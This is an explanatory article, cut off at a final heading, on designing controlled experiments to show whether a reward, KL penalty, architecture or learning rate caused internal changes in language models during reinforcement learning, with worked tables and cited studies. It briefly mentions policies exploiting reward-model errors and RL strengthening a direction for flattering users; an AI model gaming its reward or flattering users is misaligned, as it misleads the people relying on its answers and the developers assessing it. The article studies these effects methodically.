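# Designing experiments that show what caused an internal change in a language model during reinforcement learning

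## What it means to say that a training choice caused an internal change

In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, a language model writes answers, a reward scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, suit human preferences and solve problems in mathematics and programming. Besides changing the model's answers, it changes the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes from its weights while it processes a text. Researchers often attribute such internal changes to one training choice, such as the reward or the RL algorithm, but only some comparisons can support that causal claim.

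### How RL fine-tuning works

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already write fluent text. "Base model" here means this starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), even if developers have trained it to follow instructions.

In each training step, the model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to a set of probabilities, so its answers to the same prompt differ. A reward function then gives each answer a numerical score. This function can be a simple rule. For example, in *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematics answer 1 if the final result was right and 0 if it was wrong. It can also be a reward model, a second network trained to predict how good an answer is.

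The algorithm then updates the weights. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. It takes the answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. A positive result makes the answer's tokens more probable, and a negative result makes them less probable. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer is pushed up three times as strongly as each wrong one is pushed down. If all eight are correct, every result is zero, so these answers don't push the model either way. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

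Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard objective, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the answer's reward. The policy π is the model under training, viewed as a set of probabilities over answers. E is the average over prompts and over answers sampled from π. The reference model π_ref is a frozen model, usually a copy of the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when π gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under π_ref. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

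The penalty is usually included because a policy that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Even so, many recent recipes set β to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then contains no reference to the base model. The base model still affects the result because training starts from it.

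Lambert also derives the policy that would maximise this objective exactly. It is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Take a correct answer with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. At the optimum, the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). That is a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 7.4 when β is 0.5. Doubling both the reward and β leaves the optimum exactly where it was. The reward, the penalty and the reference model all act on the same probabilities, so nobody can read their separate contributions off a finished model. Real runs also stop before they reach the optimum, at a point that depends on the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and the number of steps.

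### What researchers measure inside the model

An internal measure is a number that researchers compute from a model's weights or activations. The simplest kind is a weight difference. Researchers subtract the base model's weights from the trained model's and report the size of the difference, or the share of weights that changed. They can do this without running the model on any prompts, but they learn little about what the change does.

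A second approach uses activation directions. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers, several thousand long in a mid-sized model. You can picture this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers look for a direction in this space that is associated with a property, such as refusing a request, and measure how far training shifts the average activation along it.

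A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds many directions at once by learning to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, often has a meaning that people can recognise. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted one dictionary per layer to activations pooled from the base model and its RL checkpoints, so that each feature number referred to the same direction throughout training. They defined a feature's drift as its mean activation at the end of training minus its mean at the start. In a small Qwen model trained on mathematics, the largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The features that became more active mostly marked formatting and the layout of steps, such as paragraph breaks and the delimiters around formulas.

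A crosscoder learns a single list of features for several models but gives each model its own vector for each feature. If a feature's vector is large in the RL model and almost zero in the base model, the feature probably came from the training.

Circuits describe the connections between the model's parts. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Researchers treat the blocks as the nodes of a graph and the signals passing between them as its edges. They then estimate how much removing an edge would change the model's prediction error. All of these measures have some error of their own, because they depend on the prompts and often on a fitted dictionary.

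### A cause as a difference between two averages

Write M(A, s) for the internal measure after a run under recipe A with seed s. A recipe is the full list of training settings, and the seed fixes the random choices, such as data order and sampled answers. The effect of choosing recipe A over recipe B is

average over seeds of M(A, s) − average over seeds of M(B, s)

where A and B are the same in every respect except the choice under study. The averages are there because two runs of one recipe with different seeds end with different weights and different internal measures.

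This counterfactual definition compares what happened under training choice A with what would have happened if the developers had trained the same base model under choice B. A single run can't be trained both ways, so researchers use a second group of runs, trained under B, in place of the missing outcome. They also have to specify B. "The reward caused this" could mean that the result differs from what a random reward would produce, or from what the same reward would produce with one component removed, and those two differences may not be equal.

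Comparing one model before and after training gives M(A, s) minus the value in the base model. This is a sound estimate, from a single seed, of the effect of the whole recipe compared with no training. Training introduces the reward, β, the training data, the learning rate and the number of steps together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the change. Using more prompts to measure the change makes the estimate of its size in that one model more precise but does not help identify its cause.

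The drift scores of Du and colleagues are before-and-after differences of this sort. The team also added the directions of the strengthened features to the base model's activations as it generated answers, a technique called steering. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 0.050 to 0.192, close to the RL model's 0.175. This is good causal evidence that the features affect behaviour, but it does not show whether the reward or some other part of the training recipe strengthened them.

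What a developer should do about an internal change depends on what caused it. Suppose RL has strengthened a direction associated with flattering the user. If the reward caused this, the developer should fix the reward or the preference data behind it. If a weak penalty let the model drift, raising β should help, though Lambert notes that a higher penalty can mean more training steps. If the tendency came from the base model, neither fix addresses the source, and a different starting checkpoint may be the better choice. For example, Lambert notes that models that refuse too many harmless requests after heavy earlier training can be hard to correct, and that it is often best to start again from a model that has only been pretrained.

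### The vocabulary of experiments, in one example

In a hypothetical study, a team wants to know whether adding a bonus for neat formatting to a reward for correct answers strengthens a feature that marks paragraph breaks. The team suspects that the KL penalty also affects the feature.

A factor is something the experimenter varies, and its settings are its levels. This study's two factors are the reward, with the levels "correctness only" and "correctness plus bonus", and β, with the levels 0 and 0.04. The study has a factorial design, which means it combines each level of one factor with each level of the other. This gives four combinations, and all the runs that share a combination form an arm. The team trains three replicates in each arm, which are runs that differ only in their seeds. The outcome is the feature's drift, multiplied by 100 to make it easier to read.

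| Reward | β | Drift in the three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 4, 4, 7 | 5 |
| Correctness only | 0.04 | 1, 4, 4 | 3 |
| Correctness plus bonus | 0 | 9, 13, 14 | 12 |
| Correctness plus bonus | 0.04 | 5, 5, 8 | 6 |

The bonus raises the drift by 7 when β is 0 and by 3 when β is 0.04. Its main effect is the average of the two, which is 5. The main effect of raising β, worked out in the same way, is −4. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other: here 7 − 3 = 4, because the penalty damps the effect of the bonus. (Some textbooks halve this figure.)

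A standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the value that infinitely many seeds would give. Runs within an arm have a standard deviation of about 2, so the mean of three runs has a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.2. The main effect of the bonus compares six runs with six others, so its standard error is 2 × √(1/6 + 1/6), also about 1.2. The interaction combines four means of three runs each, so its standard error is 2 × √(4/3), or about 2.3. The main effect of 5 is therefore more than four standard errors from zero, while the interaction of 4 is less than two standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance.

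In the full table, the average effect of the formatting bonus is 3 at the level of β used in the last run. A researcher who had only that run would see a drift of 8 in a feature that marks formatting, know that the reward included a formatting bonus, and could naturally attribute all 8 to the bonus.

### A published case: activation intensity

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of public models with about seven billion parameters each. Each pair was a model before and after a further stage of training. Three pairs used online RL, in which the model learns from answers it has just written. Two of these used GRPO and one used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm that trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward. The fourth pair used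 DPO (direct preference optimisation), which in its standard form learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers.

The team kept mathematics questions that both members of a pair answered correctly and at similar length, and cut the answers to a fraction of the average length. It then estimated the importance of every edge in the model's graph by multiplying the signal on the edge by the slope of the prediction error at the receiving block. Activation intensity is the average absolute importance over all edges. The team measured diversity with entropy, which is high when importance values are spread widely and low when they bunch together. A third measure, kurtosis, shows how much a few extreme edges dominate.

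On the MATH benchmark, with answers cut to a tenth of the average length, intensity rose by 19% and 24% in the GRPO pairs and by 14% in the PPO pair, but fell by less than 1% in the DPO pair. Most exceptions to this pattern involved the shortest excerpts. On the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, for example, intensity fell by about a tenth in one GRPO pair. Diversity in the DPO pair rose on GSM8K at every excerpt length but fell on MATH at two lengths out of three. Kurtosis also fell in the DPO pair, much as it did after online RL. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the sampling process is the core factor behind the contrast, because a model that keeps exploring has to use pathways that training on fixed data leaves inactive.

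According to their developers' accounts, the models differed in much more than the objective and the sampling. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes training against a learned reward model. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The DPO model comes from RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, a public release of several checkpoints.

| Trained model | Base model | Algorithm | Source of the score | β | Training problems |
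|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-RL | DeepSeekMath-Instruct | GRPO | Learned reward model | 0.04 | About 144,000 from GSM8K and MATH |
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on MetaMATH | PPO | Process reward model | 0.04 | GSM8K and MATH |
| AceReason-Nemotron | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | GRPO | Rule, 0 or 1 | 0 | About 49,000 in mathematics, then 8,520 in code |
| Qwen2.5-7B-DPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after supervised warm-up | Iterative DPO | Rule, used to rank answers | Inside the DPO loss | MATH and NuminaMath |

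The table leaves out some differences. The learning rate was 1e-6 for DeepSeekMath and AceReason-Nemotron but 1e-7 for Math-Shepherd. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question, while AceReason-Nemotron, in its mathematics stage, sampled 8 or 16 and raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The models also differ in depth, from 28 to 32 layers. When several differences occur together like this, statisticians call their effects confounded. ASTM, a standards organisation, defines confounding as "combining indistinguishably the main effect of a factor" with the effects of others.

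Intensity mostly rose in all three online-RL pairs despite different rewards, penalties and base models, so the rise probably does not depend on any one of those settings. The contrast with DPO is much weaker evidence, because it rests on one model from one run, and anything peculiar to that model could have produced it. RLHFlow also sampled new answers from the latest policy in every round, and Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), who built the model, explain that the best and worst of each batch became the preference pair. The DPO model therefore also learned from its own answers, though from less recent ones and two at a time. Zhang and colleagues allow for this when they call such training semi-offline, but it makes it harder to tell whether sampling caused the difference. RLHFlow also released PPO and iterative-DPO checkpoints that would have allowed a closer comparison, since both were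 trained from the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B model, on the same prompts and with a rule-based reward.

One experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits the causal definition much better. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K at two sampling temperatures, 0.6 and 1.0, and kept the reward and data the same, which isolates a single factor. (A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random.) Intensity climbed to a clear peak near step 120 at the lower temperature and rose much less at the higher one. Final accuracy was 51.2% at the lower temperature and 36.5% at the higher. But the team reported only one training curve per temperature, so the results don't show how much two runs at the same temperature would differ. Also, if wider exploration engages more pathways, one might expect the higher temperature to raise intensity further. The team's explanation is that sampling at 1.0 was too noisy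 to be useful. This is plausible, but it means that a result in either direction could have been made to fit.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, controlled the starting point more carefully. They trained two versions of the same base model themselves, rather than using ready-made models. Both versions trained on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one with GRPO and one with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. Using crosscoders, they found that supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features while RL made smaller, more gradual changes, and they attributed the contrast solely to the training method. However, the supervised model learned from a stronger model's solutions while the RL model learned from its own, and the supervised learning rate was fifty times higher (5e-5 against 1e-6). Both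 differences are arguably part of supervised fine-tuning as people practise it, so the comparison can still hold for the two methods as practised. But it does not show that the training objective caused the contrast, since a learning rate fifty times higher could by itself produce faster and larger changes. Training a third version with supervised fine-tuning at the RL learning rate would test that.

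## Choosing the comparison for reward, regularisation or architecture

The control arm, or comparison group, should ideally differ from the arm under study only in the suspected cause. Researchers can come close to this for the reward, because they can replace it and keep the rest of the training recipe the same. They can also change the regularisation coefficient β, but this alters both how much the model learns and how far it moves from its starting point. They can't change the architecture of an existing model.

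### The control for a reward is a random reward

Testing a claim about the reward requires a control run whose reward varies from answer to answer but carries no information about the answers. The base model is a poor control because a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of the rest of the training setup. Giving every answer the same reward doesn't work either, because GRPO then makes no update.

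Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used this control in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They started from a Qwen model that had learned to reason in Greek through supervised fine-tuning but left out the requested answer line on 24.1% of questions. From that checkpoint they trained four arms with GRPO, using the same prompts, data order, seed and hardware, and setting β to zero. Three arms used real rewards, the simplest of which scored correctness, use of the requested format and finishing within the length limit. The fourth arm received random rewards.

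Format failures fell to 2.5% under the simplest real reward and to 22.1% under the random one. The effect of the real reward is therefore about 19.6 percentage points, slightly less than the 21.6-point drop from before to after training. The team had committed in advance to withdrawing any result that the random-reward arm matched.

This is good evidence that the reward as a whole caused the change. The likely cause is the term that directly rewarded the answer line, but only an arm without that term could confirm it. Each arm also had only one seed. When the team repeated an earlier supervised run with three seeds, the same failure rate was 3%, 10% and 41%. The RL arms probably vary less because they all started from one checkpoint, but measuring how much less would take more than one seed per arm.

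Another result from the same study shows how the estimate depends on the control. One arm had an extra term that rewarded the model for obeying an instruction about which language to reason in. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, this model obeyed 53.9% of the time. That was 9.8 points more than the random-reward arm and 8.0 points more than the arm with the same reward minus the extra term. The 9.8 is the effect of the whole reward, while the 8.0 is closer to the effect of the added term. (Even the 8.0 understates it somewhat, because a language term in both arms already paid for some of this obedience.)

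Random rewards can also produce more updates than real ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and GRPO samples eight answers per question. All eight will be correct about 43% of the time, and a correctness reward then produces no update. Coin flips give all eight answers the same reward less than 1% of the time, so the control would update on about 1.7 times as many groups. Shuffling the real rewards among the answers in each group is a closer control, because it preserves the spread of the rewards and breaks only their link to the answers. The rewards in the two arms will still diverge as the model trained on real rewards improves.

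### Random rewards can change a model

Accuracy can rise even in a random-reward arm. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards of 0 or 1 decided by coin flip. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. The information in the reward therefore added only 7.7 points on this model, and a before-and-after comparison would have made its effect look almost four times as large. Random rewards mostly failed to help Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, and made some of them worse.

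Much of the Qwen gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to about 95%. A researcher tracking a feature for Python code would probably have seen it strengthen and, without a control arm, could easily have credited the correctness reward. But under the correctness reward, code use rose early and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. Late in training, the effect of the correctness reward on such a feature could be negative when measured against the random-reward arm.

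Shao and colleagues suggest that the push towards behaviour the model already produced often comes from clipping, which limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. Without clipping, random rewards should push each token's probability up about as often as down. GRPO usually updates the weights several times per batch. After each update, it divides a token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the limit set at 0.2, a common choice, a token in a rewarded answer gets no further upward push once this ratio passes 1.2, and a token in a penalised answer gets no further downward push once the ratio falls below 0.8.

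A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper ratio limit of 1.2, because that would require a probability of 1.08. Only the lower limit affects it, by keeping it from falling far. A token that starts at 0.01 has the same lower limit, but it also reaches the upper limit at 0.012, where upward pushes stop and downward pushes continue. Over many batches, random pushes therefore tend to favour whatever the model was already likely to write.

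To test this, the team switched clipping off in three different ways. The reliable gain disappeared, and runs improved or got worse depending on the seed. The February 2026 revision of the paper presents clipping as the explanation, whereas the original left the exact mechanism open.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Using the same settings and model, they found that accuracy often rose with clipping off and could fall with it on. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because under random rewards the unclipped part averages out over many batches while a small, steady bias adds up. They think the model's strength on the training problems matters more. A Llama model that had learned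 from DeepSeek-R1's answers also gained from random rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives contamination as the cause, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, cites supporting evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The review considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

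Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points, respectively. Individual runs varied widely, and one run included in the 4.5-point average went from 13.5% to 80%.

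A random-reward control should therefore start from the same base model as the main arm, use the same clipping and be run with several seeds. Results from another model can't replace it, even if that model is from the same family. The Greek study also used a Qwen model, but its control barely changed. The experiment is still useful if the control does change, because the difference between the arms estimates what the information in the reward added, and the difference between the control and the base model shows what the training did without that information.

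### Matching runs with different KL penalties

For the KL penalty, the simplest control is the same recipe with a different β, often zero, run for the same number of steps. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared β = 0.05 with β = 0 in Llama and Qwen models trained on three tasks. They measured forgetting, the loss of accuracy on tasks outside the training. Removing the penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

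Runs with different values of β also differ in other ways after the same number of steps. A weaker penalty generally lets the model move further from the base model and often lets it earn more reward. If a refusal direction has shifted more at β = 0, that may simply be because the model has learned more. Researchers may therefore want to compare runs that reached the same reward or moved the same KL distance, but each kind of matching changes which question the experiment addresses.

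| What the arms have in common | What the difference estimates | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | The full effect of β for a fixed amount of training, including its effects through reward and distance | Readers may take it for the effect at equal performance |
| Reward reached | How models with equal scores differ inside | Matching can select unusual runs, and some runs may never reach the target |
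| KL distance from the base model | How models whose outputs moved equally far differ inside | Equal distances can hide different kinds of movement |

Matching on reward or distance is risky because training changes both. In an invented example, β affects the reward but not a feature's drift. Some seeds happen to find a good strategy early, which raises both the reward and the drift.

| Seed | Reward at β = 0 | Reward at β = 0.1 | Drift at either β |
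|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky | 60 | 50 | 4 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 6 |
| Lucky | 80 | 70 | 8 |

Comparing all the runs gives the correct difference in drift, which is zero. If we compare only the runs that reached a reward of 70, we pair the average run at β = 0, which has a drift of 6, with the lucky run at β = 0.1, which has a drift of 8. The penalty then seems to increase drift by 2, but only because one seed was luckier than the other. Matching at 60 produces the same false effect. Statisticians call this error post-treatment bias. Training more seeds would make the estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

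Kirouane and Petrocheilos had the same problem with answer length. Their supervised fine-tuning cut the median length of the reasoning text from 1,010 words to 150. Among texts of equal length, the base model was at least as accurate as the fine-tuned one. But each model writes more when a question is hard for it, so texts of the same length can come from questions that are easy for one model and hard for the other. They therefore declined to draw any causal conclusion about length from this comparison.

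A team can use a target reward to decide when runs stop if it sets the rule before training. For example, it could stop every run at a reward of 70, or after 2,000 steps if the run never gets there, and then compare all the runs in each arm. This gives a valid estimate of the effect of β under that stopping rule. The estimate includes the effect of any extra steps the penalised runs needed, so it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of training length.

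### Whether KL distance captures how much a model has changed

Matching on KL distance makes sense only if that distance captures the relevant change in the model. Two groups have examined whether it does for forgetting, and their results differ.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with RL and with supervised fine-tuning. They measured distance by the forward KL, which, unlike the KL in the penalty, averages over answers sampled from the base model. In a toy task, they took a small network that had learned to classify digits and clothing and trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones. A curve based on the distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) in this task. In the language models, R² was 0.71.

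They also tested other predictors in the toy task. The penalty's version of KL did nearly as well, at 0.93. Measures of weight change scored between 0.34 and 0.58, and activation change scored 0.52 or 0.55. The same amount of activation change came with different amounts of forgetting under RL and supervised fine-tuning. Internal change and output distance are therefore separate quantities, and a study of internal changes should measure both.

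The strongest evidence in *RL's Razor* comes from an intervention. Many labellings count as correct in its toy task, and the paper identifies the one that keeps the model closest to its starting point. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. This shows that RL has no special protection against forgetting and supports distance from the starting point as the explanation, although the new labels changed what the network learned as well as how far it moved.

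*Retaining by Doing* reports a weaker relationship, a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and tasks. Squaring this gives an R² of 0.27 for a straight line, which isn't strictly comparable with the R² of a fitted curve. Pooling the tasks may also have weakened the relationship, since typical distances were in the hundreds for supervised training on an arithmetic puzzle but below 50 on general-knowledge questions. The relationship also has exceptions within a single task. A small Llama model trained on the general-knowledge questions lost 34.6 points on other tasks at a distance of 39.3 when it learned from its own correct answers. When it learned from a larger model's answers, it moved further, to 48.4, but lost only 28.9 points.

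Distance probably explains much of the forgetting within one task, but in language models the relationship is too loose to treat two runs at equal distance as equally changed. Distance can matter even though removing the KL penalty made so little difference, because the penalty is only one influence on distance. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and their RL models still stayed close to the base model. Both groups attribute RL's low forgetting mainly to learning from the model's own fresh answers.

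A better use of KL distance is to save checkpoints throughout training and plot the internal measure against distance for every run. If the curves for two values of β coincide, β probably changed how far the models moved along a similar path. If the curves separate, models at the same distance differ on the internal measure, which suggests that β changed the path. Chance can also separate the curves, as in the invented example, so the plot is best read alongside the comparison at equal steps.

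### What a comparison of base models can say about architecture

Models with different architectures come from different pretraining runs, so they also differ in their data, their tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and many other choices by their developers. Comparing RL on a Llama model with RL on a Qwen model varies all of these along with the architecture.

The OLMo-2 experiment shows how much pretraining alone can matter. The two checkpoints had the same architecture and number of parameters. The earlier one had been trained on 3,896 billion tokens, and the later one on 5 billion more, from a more carefully chosen mixture. That is only about 0.1% more text, but under identical random-reward training the later checkpoint gained several times as much as the earlier one. If the two had also differed in architecture, a researcher could easily have attributed the larger gain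 to that.

*Spurious Rewards* gives a similar example with two Qwen models of the same size. Forcing answers to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points and lowered that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points.

Comparing two base models can support a narrower claim, such as "under this recipe, the feature strengthened more in model A than in model B". To test it, researchers give each base model its own control arm and compare the two effects. The difference between the effects is an interaction between the recipe and the base model, and it is useful to a developer choosing between those two models. A claim about architectures in general would need several base models of each architecture, because models with the same architecture also differ from one another.

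The same training recipe may add different numbers of trainable parameters to different architectures. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied one supervised recipe to models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA, all of which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. They used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Because the models store their sub-networks differently, the recipe produced 28 matrices' worth of adapters for the stacked sub-networks in Alibaba's Qwen model and 4,188 separate adapter tensors in one NVIDIA model. The Qwen model had 688 million trainable parameters and the NVIDIA model had 325 million. Any difference in how the two models changed could come partly from these differences in their adapters. Tokenizers cause a similar problem, because an average activation per token depends on how the tokenizer divides the text.

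A team could support a claim about architecture itself by pretraining both architectures on the same data, in the same order and with the same tokenizer, then giving each the same RL recipe and control arm. It would need several pretraining seeds per architecture, because ten RL runs from one pretrained model are still only one example of that architecture. It would also have to decide whether to match parameter count or compute, since different architectures rarely match on both. Most teams could afford this only with small models, and the result might not hold for large ones.

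### Learning rate and tuning effort

The learning rate can distort any of these comparisons. In *Retaining by Doing*, supervised fine-tuning at a rate of 1e-4 taught the model its target task but caused severe forgetting. At 1e-5 the model forgot less but never reached the same performance on the target task, even with more passes through the data. The size of the difference from RL therefore depends partly on the rate chosen for supervised fine-tuning. The paper also used 1e-4 for its small models and 5e-6 for its large ones, so any difference between small and large models could partly reflect the twentyfold difference in learning rate.

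Using the same learning rate for every arm can make the comparison unfair, because the rate may suit one arm and not another. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, the distilled Llama model trained without clipping improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, its updates became very large and its accuracy collapsed. An internal measure taken after that point would mostly reflect the collapse, which a lower learning rate might have prevented.

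Tuning only one arm creates the opposite problem. Researchers tend to spend more effort on the method they are developing, and picking the best of many noisy runs favours that method even if the tuning achieves nothing. Suppose ten settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 3 points above their true level on average. If the other arm is equally good but has only one run, the tuned arm will appear about 3 points better on average.

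A fairer procedure is to give each arm the same number of trials over an equally wide range of settings, then rerun each arm's chosen setting with new seeds. The team should choose settings by their score on held-out problems, because choosing by the internal measure would tend to favour settings that show the effect the team hopes to find.

Shenfeld and colleagues came close to this by training both RL and supervised models under many settings and comparing the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Their conclusion doesn't depend on one favourable learning rate, but it is about each method at its best, and a method with more trials has more chances to produce a lucky run.

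Effort can also differ in evaluation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results for the same models and found discrepancies. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that using the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models, so evaluations that use it probably underestimate their starting accuracy. Part of an apparent gain in reasoning may therefore come from the model adapting to the template. A random-reward arm helps here too, because some of that adaptation can happen in both arms and cancel out in the comparison.

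## Choosing an internal measure and finding its own error

An internal measure can give different values for the same model, and a team that doesn't know how much they vary may mistake this error for an effect of training. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) found such an error in their own results in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They recorded which pairs of features were active together on 500 pieces of text, before and after fine-tuning a small Qwen model, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. When they repeated the analysis on the same type of GPU, they got exactly the same list, but on another type the list changed about as much as it did when they retrained the model with a new seed.

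The team withdrew an earlier conclusion about DPO training after redoing the analysis with the base model and all the runs on the same type of GPU. It had originally analysed the base model on a different type from most of the runs. The conclusion was based on how many of four runs moved further from the base model than any two of the runs differed from each other. The original count was zero after 12 steps, two after 29 and four after 60, which looked like a steady effect of longer training. With everything on one type of GPU, the counts were three, one and three.

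Measurement error is the variation in a measured value when the model stays the same. If it affects each run independently, it adds noise to the arms and makes real effects harder to see. If it differs between arms, for example because a team analyses one arm on different hardware, it produces a false effect that running more seeds can't remove.

### Measuring the same checkpoint again

To find the error, a team can take one trained checkpoint and its base model and repeat the whole analysis several times, changing one ingredient at a time. It should try new prompts of the same kind, a newly trained dictionary of features, and a new analysis seed, which fixes random choices such as the tokens that the analysis samples from a long text. In the hypothetical study of the formatting bonus, the repeats for one run might look like this:

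| Ingredient changed | Drift in four repeats | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 7.6, 7.9, 8.1, 8.4 | 0.3 |
| Dictionary | 6.2, 7.4, 8.9, 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Analysis seed | 7.9, 7.9, 8.0, 8.2 | 0.1 |

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent errors add up. The total measurement variance here is about 2.4, and almost all of it comes from the dictionary, so using ten times as many prompts would hardly reduce it. Runs within an arm of that study had a standard deviation of about 2, or a variance of about 4. If the team trained a new dictionary for every run, more than half of that variance would come from the measurement. Averaging each run's measurement over three dictionaries would cut the dictionary's contribution from 2.2 to 0.7, and training a dictionary usually takes much less compute than an RL run.

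Using one dictionary for every arm removes much of this noise but can still distort the effect. Suppose the dictionary splits the paragraph-break feature into two features with half the activity each. Mean drifts of 12 and 5 then become 6 and 2.5, and the measured effect of the bonus falls from 7 to 3.5. The team should therefore repeat the comparison between arms with a second and third dictionary, as well as the measurements of single checkpoints.

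Rounding sets a lower limit on what a measure can detect. Chen and colleagues scored a statistic only if its standard deviation between runs was larger than the smallest step in which they reported it, which was 0.0001. (Rounding in the number format that stores the weights can also make small updates look like no change at all.)

### Finding the same feature in a second dictionary

A newly trained dictionary lists its features in an arbitrary order, so the team first has to find the counterpart of the feature it was measuring. There may not be one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their seeds and paired the features one to one. Each feature has one direction for detecting it in an activation and another for rebuilding the activation. They counted a feature as shared if both directions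 gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, trained with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so a convincing label is poor evidence that a feature will reappear with another seed.

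*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a similar limit for transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate a feed-forward block. Only about 22,000 features in a million-feature transcoder recurred across seeds, so a larger dictionary is unlikely to fix the problem.

Measuring a group of related features may work better than measuring one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that unstable features fall within regions of activation space that recur across dictionaries, even though each dictionary divides a region differently. Stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. A team could train several dictionaries before looking at any arm of the experiment, then track only the features, or groups of features, that appear in most of the dictionaries.

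Matching features by direction alone can mislead when the base models come from separate pretraining runs. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), at least 98% of features had a match across pretraining seeds at a looser threshold of 0.5, but a dictionary trained on one seed's activations failed on the other's. A team comparing base models should therefore check that a dictionary can rebuild each model's activations.

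### How much circuits change between repeats

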